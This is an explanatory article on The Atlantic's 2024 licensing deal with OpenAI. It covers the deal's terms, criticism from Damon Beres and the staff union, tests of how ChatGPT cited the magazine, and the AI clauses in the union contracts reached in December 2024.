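# Criticism of The Atlantic's OpenAI deal from its own writers and union

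## What The Atlantic agreed with OpenAI and what it kept private

The Atlantic, an American magazine of politics and culture first published in 1857, announced a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 29 May 2024. The partnership is a licensing deal, in which a publisher lets an AI company use its articles in return for money, technology or both. Many publishers have signed such deals, but at The Atlantic some of the sharpest criticism came from inside. Damon Beres, its technology editor, criticised the deal the same day in an essay for the magazine, *A Devil’s Bargain With OpenAI* (2024), and the staff union demanded to know the terms the next day. The critics claim that such deals leave publishers dependent on a platform that will not repay them, that management denied staff information and job protection, and that a magazine taking OpenAI's money may cover the company less freely.

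### The magazine, its owner and its staff

Laurene Powell Jobs owns The Atlantic through Emerson Collective, her investment and philanthropic company. Nicholas Thompson, who struck the deal, has been chief executive since 2021, according to the notes for his episode of the podcast Masters of Scale, *From Signalgate to wild tariff swings*. He previously edited Wired, a technology magazine. Jeffrey Goldberg, the editor in chief, runs the journalism and answers to the board rather than to Thompson, as Owens (2026) noted in *The Atlantic’s CEO enters his influencer era*, quoting the news site Semafor.

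The Atlantic Union, part of the NewsGuild of New York, has two bargaining units, one for editorial staff and one for business and technology staff. Both signed the protest of 30 May 2024.

The Atlantic had just passed one million subscriptions and become profitable when it signed the deal, and by September 2026 it had 1.6 million subscribers, according to Channels with Peter Kafka's *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*. Subscriptions bring in most of its revenue. In 2024, Thompson described the company as profitable, though not massively so.

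### Training on articles and displaying them

OpenAI can use an article in two quite different ways, and much of the argument turns on the difference.

The first is training. A language model, the kind of program that produces ChatGPT's answers, contains a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers set them by running huge quantities of text through the model and adjusting the numbers until it predicts the text well. Each article changes the parameters slightly. The finished model can sometimes reproduce a passage, but it has no index of which article shaped which answer, and its developers cannot simply remove one magazine's contribution afterwards.

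Display happens later, when somebody asks a question. In AI search, the chatbot looks up web pages and passes the relevant text to the model, which uses it to write an answer. Attribution here means naming the publication and linking to it, which the system can do because it has just fetched the page. Publishers can expect little besides payment from licensing their work for training, but licensing it for display may also bring them readers if people click the links.

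Axios reported in *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* that OpenAI may train its models on the magazine's archive and use current articles to answer users' questions. OpenAI's official announcement, *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024), describes at some length how users will discover the magazine's stories in ChatGPT. It does not use the word "training", so a reader could easily have missed that part of the deal.

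### The exchange, part by part

Thompson gave the fullest public account of the contract in July 2024 on Decoder, a podcast from the technology site The Verge. The host, Nilay Patel, had a potential conflict of interest because The Verge's parent company, Vox Media, had announced its own OpenAI deal on the same day as The Atlantic. In the transcript, *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI*, Thompson divided the agreement into "three parts, four parts, depending on how you look at it".

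Thompson began by saying that OpenAI may train on The Atlantic's articles for two years, and that the magazine has "some controls" over what the models may then give to users. Patel raised the concern that OpenAI would train its models, let the contract lapse and keep the benefit for good. Thompson answered that OpenAI must destroy the data. It may use the articles for any model it builds during the two years, but a later one (his example was GPT-6) would need a new agreement. He valued the clause partly because it would give the magazine more leverage in the next negotiation.

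That answers only part of the worry. Thompson said the clause covers OpenAI's copies of the articles and its future models. He did not mention any duty to withdraw models already trained on the articles, so what those models learned from The Atlantic stays in them for as long as OpenAI keeps them running. The safeguard also depends on OpenAI assembling fresh data for each new model. Thompson said it does, but nobody outside the company can easily check.

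The second part of the deal gives The Atlantic technology credits, in effect prepaid use of OpenAI's models, which the magazine's engineers use to build their own tools. Without the credits, Thompson said, the team might have had to rely on Llama, Meta's free model. OpenAI might also provide engineering help. In the announcement, the companies also promised the product team "privileged access" to OpenAI's technology in return for feedback on how news could work better in ChatGPT.

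Much of this work was meant for Atlantic Labs, a website the magazine was developing for experiments with AI tools from OpenAI and other companies. Its first product was a Chrome extension that shows related Atlantic stories to people reading other websites. One engineer was also building an AI search of the magazine's archive, though Thompson did not know whether readers would ever see it. The Atlantic (2024), the magazine's version of the announcement, says that the editorial team has no part in Labs and that the magazine does not use AI to create its journalism. OpenAI's version includes neither assurance.

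The deal also covered search. When the companies signed, ChatGPT had a browsing mode that could link to web pages, and OpenAI had said it would build a full search product. The Atlantic agreed to be included in that product, and OpenAI promised that answers drawing on the magazine would credit it and link to the full article. Asked whether the contract guaranteed any traffic, Thompson said it did not, though some was already arriving.

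The last part lets the magazine's staff report problems to OpenAI, such as faults in how ChatGPT's browsing mode builds links to news sites. Thompson said these problems then get fixed. He saw this as a way to influence a product still being developed, which was a large part of his case for signing.

Anna Bross, a spokeswoman for The Atlantic, described the deal as "not a syndication license", meaning that OpenAI had not bought the right to republish the magazine's articles in ChatGPT. This is consistent with the controls on output that Thompson mentioned, but neither of them specified the limit. A reader who gets a thorough summary may have as little reason to click as one who gets the whole text. Thompson acknowledged the danger of a 900-word summary of a 901-word article and hoped it would be addressed by norms, which the AI search industry had yet to settle.

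### What the companies did not disclose

The main detail kept private is the price. Thompson told Patel that a nondisclosure agreement covered it, and would describe it only as "a fair exchange in value". He did say that the money was material to the magazine's revenue in 2024 and 2025, and that nobody should count on it for 2026. He had also made a rough estimate of how much value journalism had created for OpenAI and what share of that The Atlantic could claim. He said the result was roughly the price the two sides agreed on, though he admitted that it varied greatly depending on how much weight each factor was given.

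Neither company has published the contract. Thompson said that a deal like this has about 20 important terms, but he described only a handful. The undisclosed terms include the size of the credits, the exact limits on what ChatGPT may reproduce, and whether the search and technology parts run for the same two years as the training permission. According to the union, when staff asked about the terms in May 2024, both companies declined to answer and pointed them to press reports.

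Patel, who manages The Verge's journalists, knew little about his employer's contract because Vox Media keeps its business and editorial sides separate. Thompson said antitrust law prevented him from negotiating jointly with Vox Media's chief executive, Jim Bankoff, to get better terms for both companies.

### Other publishers' deals and the New York Times lawsuit

Reported prices for other publishers' AI deals give a sense of scale. The widest collection is *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), which the public relations trade site Everything-PR compiles from press reports. It needs some care because it misdates The Atlantic's deal to June 2024 and gives dollar figures for only about one in five entries. The figure for Dotdash Meredith, the publisher of People, is more reliable. Willison (2025) took it from reporting on the parent company's accounts and calculated that it was about 1% of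 Dotdash Meredith's revenue.

| Publisher | Deal with OpenAI | Reported length | Reported payment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Springer (Politico, Business Insider) | December 2023 | Three years | About $13 million a year | Everything-PR |
| News Corp (The Wall Street Journal) | May 2024 | Five years | $250 million or more in total | Everything-PR |
| Dotdash Meredith | May 2024 | Not stated | About $16 million a year | Willison |
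| Vox Media (The Verge, New York Magazine) | 29 May 2024 | "Multi-year" | Not disclosed | Axios |
| The Atlantic | 29 May 2024 | Two years for training | Not disclosed | The Verge |

Even these figures are uncertain. The Decoder's *Vox Media and The Atlantic sign licensing agreements with OpenAI* put the Axel Springer deal at tens of millions a year, well above the figure in the table. All three publishers with a reported price are also far larger than The Atlantic, a single magazine. A closer guide may be the range OpenAI reportedly offered news organisations in 2024, which Everything-PR gives as $1 million to $5 million a year. No public information shows whether The Atlantic's fee fell within that range.

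The Atlantic deal had an ordinary structure. Vox Media's deal, which OpenAI announced in *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), has the same main elements: articles for ChatGPT, attribution, and OpenAI technology for the publisher's own products. Vox Media also planned to use that technology for advertising and shopping recommendations.

The New York Times had instead sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles without permission, and it reportedly wants damages in the billions. The central question is whether such copying counts as fair use, the rule in American copyright law that permits some unlicensed use of protected work. One of the four factors courts weigh is the effect of the new use on the market for the original. If publishers routinely sell the right to train on their articles, as The Atlantic did, the Times can argue that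 OpenAI took something with a known market and price. Thompson thought his deal made a Times victory somewhat more likely for this reason, though he expected many other things to matter more.

Thompson had also considered a lawsuit. He told Patel that Powell Jobs would have paid for one if he had made the case that it was best for serious journalism. He weighed the likely proceeds and costs against OpenAI's offer and took the offer. Thompson said every news organisation will get much more money from AI companies if the Times wins its case, and much less if it loses.

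Nearly three years after the filing, no court has settled the point. Everything-PR's entry of late November 2026 lists the case as in discovery and pre-trial before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. By September, evidence about a paywall violation had become public, and Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, reported that it could strengthen publishers in licensing talks. Some publishers that sued OpenAI have also signed licensing deals. The Times licenses its articles to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, and the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo ended its suit against OpenAI in May 2026 by signing a deal.

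### Where the deal stands in late 2026

If the two years ran from the announcement, OpenAI's permission to train on The Atlantic's articles expired at the end of May 2026. No account published by early December 2026 reports that the deal was renewed, changed or ended.

The available evidence doesn't clearly show whether the deal was renewed or ended. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) still listed The Atlantic as an OpenAI partner in June, and Everything-PR still listed the deal in late November, describing it as "multi-year" with undisclosed terms. However, such trackers record signings and can easily keep listing a deal after it has ended. In September 2026, Thompson discussed what the deal "has and hasn't delivered" on Peter Kafka's podcast, but the published summary mentions neither a renewal nor an end. Some publishers do announce renewals. Future (2026), a British publisher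 of specialist magazines, issued a press release on 3 December saying it had renewed its partnership with OpenAI.

The deal may also have continued in a different form. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) used a log kept by the analyst Rob Kelly and found that training is becoming less common in these contracts, so a second agreement might cover only search. The Atlantic also supplies articles to Gist, an answer engine from ProRata.ai, which shares half of its revenue with publishers.

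## The "devil's bargain" argument and how it has held up

Beres wrote his essay for The Atlantic on the day Thompson announced the deal to staff by email. Most of the essay is about OpenAI and what happened to publishers that had relied on technology companies before.

### Beres's case against the deal

Beres began by saying that AI companies had trained generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, on huge amounts of material without its makers' permission. People had also used it to spread convincing fake media and child sexual abuse imagery. Its rise coincided with a terrible period for journalism, in which several thousand people had lost their jobs in a year and a half. He wrote that OpenAI had behaved in an "erratic, ethically questionable manner" and put growth ahead of caution. He found it an unlikely rescuer for the news business.

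He had also seen publishers do this before. Once anyone could publish online, newspapers and magazines had to compete for readers, and the easiest way to reach them was through platforms such as Facebook and Google. Publishers then shaped their work to suit those platforms, writing clickbait for social media and stuffing pages with search terms to rank higher on Google.

Beres doubted that the technology was reliable enough to carry journalism. Days earlier, Google's AI search summaries had suggested that people eat rocks and put glue in pizza sauce. A chatbot might attribute invented ideas to a journalist, and he wondered how many readers would check. He also feared that generative AI could destroy the internet as people know it, and asked what it would mean for a journalism company to be complicit.

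He wrote that generative AI "could turn out to be fine", and that retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind AI search, might fix some of the errors. But he still thought the path might be a dead end, because language models predict likely words rather than look up facts.

Later events can show whether OpenAI credited publishers properly and whether the deals left publishers better off or merely dependent, but they cannot settle whether OpenAI should have asked permission before training.

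### What the BuzzFeed example can prove

Beres's main example of dependence was BuzzFeed. In 2016, when investors valued the company at $1.7 billion, Facebook was paying it to make live video, including one in which staff wrapped rubber bands around a watermelon until it exploded. Facebook later ended its news partnerships, and by May 2024 BuzzFeed was worth roughly $100 million, about 6% of its 2016 valuation. Facebook's parent company, Meta, was worth about $1.2 trillion.

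The lost video payments probably don't explain most of the fall, because BuzzFeed went public years after Facebook had stopped paying publishers for live video, in a December 2021 merger that valued it at about $1.5 billion. Facebook may have done more damage by showing less news in its main feed, which had brought BuzzFeed much of its audience. Beres offered no figures to separate this from a weak advertising market or BuzzFeed's own mistakes, so his example cannot show how much of the $1.6 billion fall Facebook caused. It does show that a platform can drop its news partners and continue to prosper.

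Thompson told Beres that the trouble came from publishers that "became wholly dependent" on Facebook's video service. The Atlantic, by contrast, earned most of its money from subscribers. Thompson told The Verge that his team had also tried to estimate how much a better chatbot would hurt the magazine. They took the 100 Google searches that most often led people to it, added a random sample of less common ones, and asked which searches a perfect chatbot would make unnecessary. People asking about the meaning of life would no longer need to visit an Atlantic article, but people searching for The Atlantic by name would still come. The team concluded that traffic would fall much more steeply than subscriptions, and Thompson thought the magazine would take a real hit but survive.

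### Lessin's advice to refuse

The week before, The Atlantic had published a harsher attack on such deals, Lessin (2024), *Media Companies Are Making a Huge Mistake With AI*. Jessica Lessin, chief executive of the technology news site The Information, reviewed a decade of failed partnerships with technology companies. She began with The Daily, an iPad publication that Rupert Murdoch launched in 2011 and closed the following year after reportedly spending $40 million. Publishers later made shows for Facebook, which cancelled them, and took Google's money to offer articles free through search, which eroded their subscriptions.

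Lessin considered AI deals worse than the earlier ones. Ten years before, publishers could plausibly believe that technology companies wanted to distribute news, but AI companies, she argued, want to give people a single answer, perhaps with a small footnote that "no user will ever click on". She also saw no sound way to set a price. Some publishers wanted a share of revenue proportional to their share of the training data, but they could not check an AI company's calculations. She urged publishers to be patient and "have the integrity to say no".

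OpenAI also lacked Google's track record. Publishers had years of experience with the traffic Google sent them, so they could at least judge its promises. OpenAI was asking them to rely on a search product it had not yet launched.

AI companies may take articles even from publishers that refuse a deal. In *Publishers are fighting the wrong battle against AI*, Pachal (2026) drew on a report by TollBit, which handles payments between publishers and AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. He concluded that even well-resourced publishers cannot keep every crawler out. Thompson said in *How to save a magazine*, a January 2026 interview with Masters of Scale, that AI companies ignored the standard file The Atlantic posted asking crawlers to stay away. The magazine now blocks them through Cloudflare, a company that manages website traffic. He wished the industry had started blocking sooner,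 because it gives publishers some leverage.

A publisher that refuses a deal may therefore also have to sue, and Lessin worried that even the lawsuits would end in deals. The New York Times has since licensed its content to Amazon, though it is still suing OpenAI.

### Thompson's case for signing

Thompson compared AI to a hurricane heading for journalism. He told The Verge that it was tempting to be angry at the hurricane, but that a sensible farmer would work out which new crops to plant. He thought AI was more likely to be good for serious journalism if publishers took part in its development.

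Thompson's own lesson from the Facebook years was that publishers should get involved early. Facebook's news feed had displayed established publications and obscure imitators with equal prominence, so someone in Macedonia could set up a site that looked just like a real one. He thought a few early design changes might have prevented some of the harm. AI search was at that early stage in 2024, with companies still deciding how much text to show and how links should work.

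He also saw the deal as a hedge. If AI search stayed poor, people would keep using Google, which would keep sending readers to The Atlantic, and if it became good, The Atlantic would already be part of it. Asked to look three years ahead, he said AI companies would "absolutely not" send as many readers as Google did in 2024, but he hoped they would send some.

He was right that AI search was coming. In October 2026 Google's shares fell more than 12% in a day, and Battelle, who wrote a book about the company, took the drop as proof that AI answers were weakening its search business. The shift to AI search makes it more important for publishers to appear there, but does not show that they gain much from it.

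Thompson also argued that each deal helps set a market price, which makes further deals easier and may help publishers that sue. A market did develop. The analyst Rob Kelly had logged 99 AI licensing deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot. In late November, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported another multi-year agreement.

Publishers have less control over the price than Thompson hoped. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) describes a market in which buyers set the price. Three weeks later, Pachal wrote in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (2026) that the big agreements appeared to be slowing down. A low price could weaken part of Thompson's argument, since OpenAI could cite it in court as evidence that the articles were not worth much.

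For a publisher that needs money soon, a modest deal may still be better than a lawsuit. Axios noted in 2024 that some deals might bring in as much as a settlement, and much faster.

### Did ChatGPT credit and link to The Atlantic?

OpenAI had promised that ChatGPT would name The Atlantic and link to the full article when it drew on the magazine's work. Four weeks after the announcement, Matteo Wong tested this for The Atlantic (2024). He asked ChatGPT about Donald Trump calling Americans who died in war "suckers" and "losers", which the magazine had revealed in 2020. ChatGPT correctly named The Atlantic but linked to Yahoo News, Military Times and a fact-checking site. It also gave a broken link when asked for Politico's original article on the leaked Supreme Court abortion ruling.

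Wong explained that such errors can arise when a chatbot's web search returns the wrong pages, or when the model misreads good ones or invents something to fill a gap. Chirag Shah, a search expert at the University of Washington, told him there was also a conflict in the design, because language models are useful for combining information freely but must stay close to a source to attribute it accurately. Other researchers expected large improvements, though Tianyu Gao of Princeton doubted that accuracy would reach 99% any time soon.

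Andrew Deck tested ten of OpenAI's partner publications for Nieman Lab in the same month. He asked ChatGPT for links to their best-known investigations, and it made up addresses for stories from all ten. One of them was Alex Reisner's Atlantic investigation of Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that AI developers had used for training. ChatGPT correctly named Reisner and the magazine, then gave an address that was wrong in two places:

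| Part of the address | ChatGPT's version | One of the real articles |
|---|---|---|
| Section and date | Technology, September 2023 | Technology, September 2023 |
| Words from the subject | books3 dataset ai copyright infringement | books3 database generative ai training copyright infringement |
| Article number | 675324 | 675363 |

This is to be expected from a system that predicts text. The Atlantic's web addresses follow a regular pattern, so the model could produce a likely one without looking it up. The section and date were predictable, but the article number was close to arbitrary. A reader who clicked the link landed on a different technology story from the same month.

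Deck also found that ChatGPT named the right publication in almost all of his tests, and that links in parentheses after a statement were much more accurate than links elsewhere in its answers. He noted that his tests were not a full audit. The union nonetheless cited the faulty links to support its demand to see the terms of the deal.

OpenAI replied that the citation features in its contracts were part of an enhanced experience "still in development and not yet available in ChatGPT". The June 2024 tests therefore show how ChatGPT handled its new partners' work before those features launched.

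By November 2024 OpenAI had launched that product, ChatGPT search, and Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested it. For CJR's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), the center asked ChatGPT to identify the publication, date and web address of 200 quotations, ten from each of 20 publishers. It used only quotations for which Google or Bing listed the original article in the top three results. ChatGPT's answers were partly or entirely wrong for 153 of the 200, and only seven answers gave any sign of doubt.

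Most of these errors involved publishers that had not blocked OpenAI's search crawler. Forty of the 200 quotations came from publishers that had. Even if ChatGPT got all 40 wrong, it made at least 113 errors on the other 160, or about 71%. ChatGPT frequently miscited The Atlantic even though the magazine had licensed its articles to OpenAI and allowed all of the company's crawlers. The New York Times had blocked the crawlers, and in one case ChatGPT credited a Times article to a website that had copied all of it.

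OpenAI called this "an atypical test of our product" and complained that the Tow Center had withheld its data. The first point is partly fair, because people more often ask a chatbot about a subject than paste in a quotation and ask who wrote it. Ten quotations per publisher is also too few to rank one publisher against another, and the researchers called for more rigorous experiments. But an ordinary search engine could do the task, and ChatGPT usually failed at it without warning the user.

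Two larger studies in 2025 found that the problem continued. In March the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools a similar task and found that they answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles and signalled doubt 15 times. In October the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study closer to everyday use, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to news questions. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT miscites The Atlantic today.

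### What the links have brought in

Publishers benefit little from accurate links that nobody follows, but Lessin's prediction that no user would ever click on them was too strong. Thompson told The Verge in July 2024 that ChatGPT was already sending The Atlantic some readers, though he gave no number. The Media Copilot's *What publishers should get from AI besides money* (2026) described visits from AI services as "tiny but valuable".

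ChatGPT's referrals to websites rose sharply in 2026, but brands benefited more than news sites. Pachal (2026), in *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge*, reported data from the web analytics company Similarweb showing that referrals jumped 157% on 7 May and stayed at that level. The share that went to brands' homepages rose from roughly 25% to 60%. ChatGPT had begun to put links to companies in the body of its answers, where people are more likely to click, but it kept the links in answers about the news at the bottom.

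Those figures do not necessarily mean that news sites lost readers. For every 100 visits before the change, there were 257 afterwards. Visits to somewhere other than a brand's homepage rose from about 75 to about 103, an increase of 37%. News sites received only some of those visits, and the figures do not show how much of the increase went to them.

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on the same day. Pachal cited an analysis suggesting that OpenAI was using clicks on the new links to help train a system for ranking ads. If so, OpenAI had a commercial reason to favour brands, and publishers had little say in it. This is close to what Beres feared, since a platform can change what it rewards at any time. Some publishers are already adapting. *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that the company is testing new formats for AI bots.

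The Atlantic has grown with little sign of depending on OpenAI. It had 1.46 million subscribers in January 2026, up from about one million when it signed the deal, and Thompson attributed the growth mainly to hundreds of paywall and pricing experiments. He told Masters of Scale that he remained completely confident in his decision to sign. But he sounded much like his critics when discussing the wider relationship between publishers and AI companies, saying that "none of these partners can be trusted" because they put their own profits first.

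Thompson also said that one-time licensing fees were not a lasting answer. Google had copied articles but sent readers back, which had worked for both sides, and AI companies had found no equivalent. He suggested several ways to share the benefits with publishers. ProRata, whose answer engine The Atlantic already supplies, works out how much each publication contributed to an answer and shares revenue on that basis, so a magazine that supplied 6% of an answer would receive 3% of the revenue. A chatbot could also offer subscriptions to people likely to buy them, or let existing subscribers connect their accounts and get answers that draw on the magazine. None of the big AI companies had adopted any of these ideas.

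By September 2026 Thompson had told the podcast Channels with Peter Kafka that publishers may have to earn income from bots and from agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, as these take over more of the web. Bots already generate more web traffic than people, according to Cloudflare figures cited in The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026). In 2024 Thompson had valued ChatGPT's links partly because some people who followed them might subscribe. An agent that reads an article and reports back gives the magazine no chance to gain a subscriber, so publishers would have to find a way to charge for the agent's reading.

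## The union's campaign for disclosure and job protection

The Atlantic Union first asked to see the contract. In its statement of 30 May 2024, it called the deal "opaque" and complained that members had learned about it largely from outside sources.

The union wanted management to give staff the terms immediately and then hold a company-wide meeting to answer questions "honestly, clearly, and without spin". Members asked exactly what the magazine had licensed and what would happen to the archive of their work. They also quoted Lessin's essay and asked why management believed this partnership would turn out better than the ones she described.

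Unions at other publishers with OpenAI deals also protested. Staff at New York magazine, which Vox Media owns, had proposed AI rules in contract talks in March and were still waiting for an answer when Vox Media signed, according to the NewsGuild of New York's statement *New York Magazine Union Demands Transparency on Vox Media’s OpenAI Partnership* (2024). In June, union members at Business Insider complained that ChatGPT would not link directly to their scoops even when they told it to, MediaPost reported in *'Business Insider' Reporters Say OpenAI Is Not Linking To Their Scoops*. TIME's union contract already provided for an Editorial Standards Committee, but management signed with OpenAI without telling the committee, the union said in *TIME Union Deeply Concerned About Deals With OpenAI and Fox Verify* (2024).

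### From the terms of the deal to jobs

The May statement did not mention layoffs. Axios pointed out a few days later that the AI deals publishers had signed so far were mostly licensing agreements, with no changes to newsroom staffing. The Atlantic was expanding its newsroom that year. But the deal also let the magazine build with OpenAI's technology, and journalists had seen G/O Media lay off staff in 2023, days after it announced plans to use AI in stories.

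David A. Graham, a staff writer on the union's bargaining committee, told Nieman Lab in June that the made-up links were "deeply concerning" and showed why the union had questioned the agreement. He wanted the company to disclose more about the deal and work with the union to protect the magazine's journalism. Bross replied that The Atlantic was reporting errors to OpenAI and that taking part in AI search early could help it build an audience.

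On 1 August nearly 60 journalists, led by some of the magazine's best-known writers, signed a letter to Thompson and Goldberg. The bargaining committee delivered it during a negotiating session. The letter asked the company to "stop prioritizing its bottom line", according to the NewsGuild of New York's *We must have a voice in how AI affects our work* (2024). The Guild added that Thompson was talking openly to reporters about the deal while he and other executives rebuffed the union's requests for details. Thompson had discussed the deal at length on The Verge's podcast weeks earlier.

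The letter's signatories accepted that AI might have a place at The Atlantic, but they wanted a voice in how it affected their work. They quoted their editors' description of the magazine as "made by humans, for humans" and said they could not agree more.

Harrison Dupré, in *The Atlantic's Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI*, quoted the letter's main complaint, which was that ChatGPT made up links to partner publications, including The Atlantic, and sent readers to other sites' rewrites of the magazine's reporting. The tests that summer supported this complaint, but a union contract with The Atlantic could not fix ChatGPT. Only the OpenAI deal could provide a remedy, and the union had not seen it.

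The journalists also objected to OpenAI's demand for reporters' notes and interview memos in its lawsuit with The New York Times. Such documents can identify confidential sources, so the demand raised the question of whether OpenAI was a suitable partner for a magazine that depends on such sources. OpenAI had made no similar demand of The Atlantic, as far as anyone has reported.

Their remaining complaint was that management had yet to bring "a meaningful proposal on AI" to the negotiations. The union was better placed to address this complaint than the others.

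### Why the contract talks gave the union leverage

American labour law requires an employer to bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, but not usually over the company's sales to other businesses. A magazine also generally owns the copyright in what its employees write for it. The Atlantic could therefore license its archive without the union's consent. Employers must give a union the information it needs for bargaining, but a union that wants to see a commercial contract must normally show that the contract is relevant to its members' working conditions.

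Layoffs and the use of AI in editorial work directly affect those conditions. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*, Adam Forman, a lawyer at Epstein Becker & Green, said that even when contracts leave decisions about AI to employers, they "still have to give notice to the union and discuss the effects".

The Atlantic Union also benefited from not having a contract yet. Editorial staff had organised in 2021 and business and technology staff in 2022, and the two units were bargaining together. Management needed the union's agreement to settle pay, discipline and office attendance, so the union could hold out for AI clauses in the same package. Staff without a contract also do not face the strike ban found in most union contracts.

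Jon Schleuss, president of NewsGuild-CWA, the NewsGuild of New York's national union, said in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) that "without a contract and without a union, you have no say". But even a contract may not guarantee workers a say in licensing deals, since TIME's management had bypassed a committee that its union contract provided for.

### Management's offer and the union's answer

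The Washington Post covered the letter in *‘A magazine made by humans’*, and Slashdot's *Journalists at 'The Atlantic' Demand Assurances Their Jobs Will Be Protected* quoted the article at length. Bross told the Post that company leaders "agree with the general principles" in the letter and had therefore recently proposed committing not to use AI to publish content "without human review and editorial oversight". The union's bargaining committee replied that the company had "flatly refused to commit to not replacing employees with AI".

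Both statements can be true because the offer and the demand covered different things. The offer would have protected readers from unchecked text, but it would not have protected anyone's job. A magazine could dismiss half its writers, have an AI system draft their articles and still keep a promise of human review if an editor checked each draft.

Management's reasons for refusing are not public. Lawyers told Bloomberg Government that companies generally want flexibility in these negotiations so they can respond as the technology changes. But in July, Ziff Davis had accepted the kind of commitment The Atlantic was resisting, agreeing not to lay off union members at Mashable, PCMag and Lifehacker because of generative AI.

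The union continued its campaign in public. A petition by Sean Mackell, *Tell EIC Jeffrey Goldberg The Atlantic is a Magazine Made by Humans*, asked supporters to write to Goldberg and Thompson calling for a contract with job protections and a say over AI. In September, members handed out leaflets and rallied at The Atlantic Festival, the company's biggest annual event. Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York, said management had told the bargaining committee that managers were too busy planning the festival to negotiate.

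AI was one of several unsettled issues by then. In the Guild's festival announcement, *The Atlantic Union to bosses* (2024), members also asked for reasonable remote-work policies and protection against arbitrary discipline. Chris Barna, a systems architect who chaired the business and technology unit, said management was "still not listening". About two weeks after the rally, NewsGuild-CWA reported that more than 1,000 people had signed the petition.

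### The contracts of December 2024

In December 2024, the two sides reached tentative agreements on two three-year contracts, the first for each unit (NewsGuild-CWA, 2024). The contracts raised wages by an average of 17% over their term. The lowest editorial salary rose from $55,000 to $69,000, and the lowest in business and technology rose from $42,500 to $66,000.

According to NewsGuild-CWA's *NewsGuild of New York reaches contract deal with the Atlantic*, the editorial unit's contract limited any use of AI for editorial work and gave the unit oversight of it. The contract also set standards for transparency and disclosure and banned deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Members of either unit who lost their jobs in an AI-related layoff would receive four extra weeks of severance pay.

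Both units also won "just cause" protection, which requires an employer to have a fair reason and follow a fair process before disciplining or dismissing someone. Most American employers can dismiss workers for almost any reason. Just cause would help a writer whom management wanted to fire for poor performance, but it does not normally prevent layoffs to cut costs or reorganise, so it could not replace a ban on AI layoffs.

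Graham said he "could not be more proud" of what the units had won. The company said in a statement, quoted in MediaPost's *Unionized Workers Attain A Contract Deal With 'The Atlantic'*, that the agreements upheld the magazine's values and set it up for "business growth, and innovation".

The Guild expected members to vote on ratifying the contracts in the following weeks, but it did not announce a result in its later posts about The Atlantic. If members approved the contracts around the turn of the year, the contracts would probably run until late 2027 or early 2028. The Guild's summary does not include the exact wording of the AI clauses, so "oversight" could mean anything from a veto to attendance at occasional meetings.

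The union did best on the issues it could settle in bargaining. It had asked for just cause and got it for everyone. Editorial staff had asked for a say over AI in their work, and they got rules that went further than management's summer offer of human review. The Guild lists no such rules for the business and technology unit, which includes engineers like Barna, even though the OpenAI deal gave the magazine's engineers tools to work with. The company also agreed not to require four days a week in the office before 2026 and to set out how staff could apply for remote or hybrid jobs.

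The union made less progress on keeping AI from replacing staff. The severance clause makes AI-related layoffs more expensive but does not forbid them. Four weeks' pay at the new editorial minimum is about $5,300, much less than the annual salary the company would save. The clause also gives management a reason to attribute a layoff to something else, such as falling revenue, in which case the union would have to show that AI was involved.

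Management seems not to have met the union's original demand. Neither the union nor the company has announced that staff saw the terms of the OpenAI deal or that management held the meeting staff had asked for. NewsGuild-CWA was still calling the deal "opaque" after the September rally, and its December announcement did not mention OpenAI.

### How other newsrooms' AI clauses compare

Four other groups of NewsGuild members won stronger promises about layoffs than the Guild announced at The Atlantic.

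| Publisher | Date of agreement | AI and layoffs | Other AI terms on jobs and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis (Mashable, PCMag, Lifehacker) | July 2024 | No layoffs resulting from generative AI | No resulting cuts to base pay; AI may not fill vacancies |
| The Atlantic | December 2024 | Four extra weeks' severance | None announced |
| The New Republic | About January 2025 | AI "can't be used in layoffs" | AI may not replace union members' work or fill vacancies |
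| New York magazine | February 2025 | No layoffs "due solely" to AI; four extra weeks' severance if AI is part of the cause | None announced |
| TIME | May 2026 | No layoffs due to AI | None announced |

New York magazine's contract is the closest match. It offers the same four weeks of extra severance but also bans job cuts made "solely" because of AI, according to the NewsGuild of New York's *Unionized New York Magazine staff reach contract deal with magazine, Vox Media* (2025). That ban is narrow because a company rarely has only one reason for cutting jobs. If it can point to a weak advertising market as well as AI, it may owe only the severance.

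The New Republic's contract deals with this problem better. According to NewsGuild-CWA's *New Republic Union secures three-year deal with $21k increase in salary floor*, AI may serve only as a tool and may not do union members' work in their place or fill their posts when they leave. A ban on layoffs alone would not stop a publisher from shrinking its staff by not replacing people who leave. In *Fair AI*, MediaPost reported a similar rule on vacancies at Ziff Davis.

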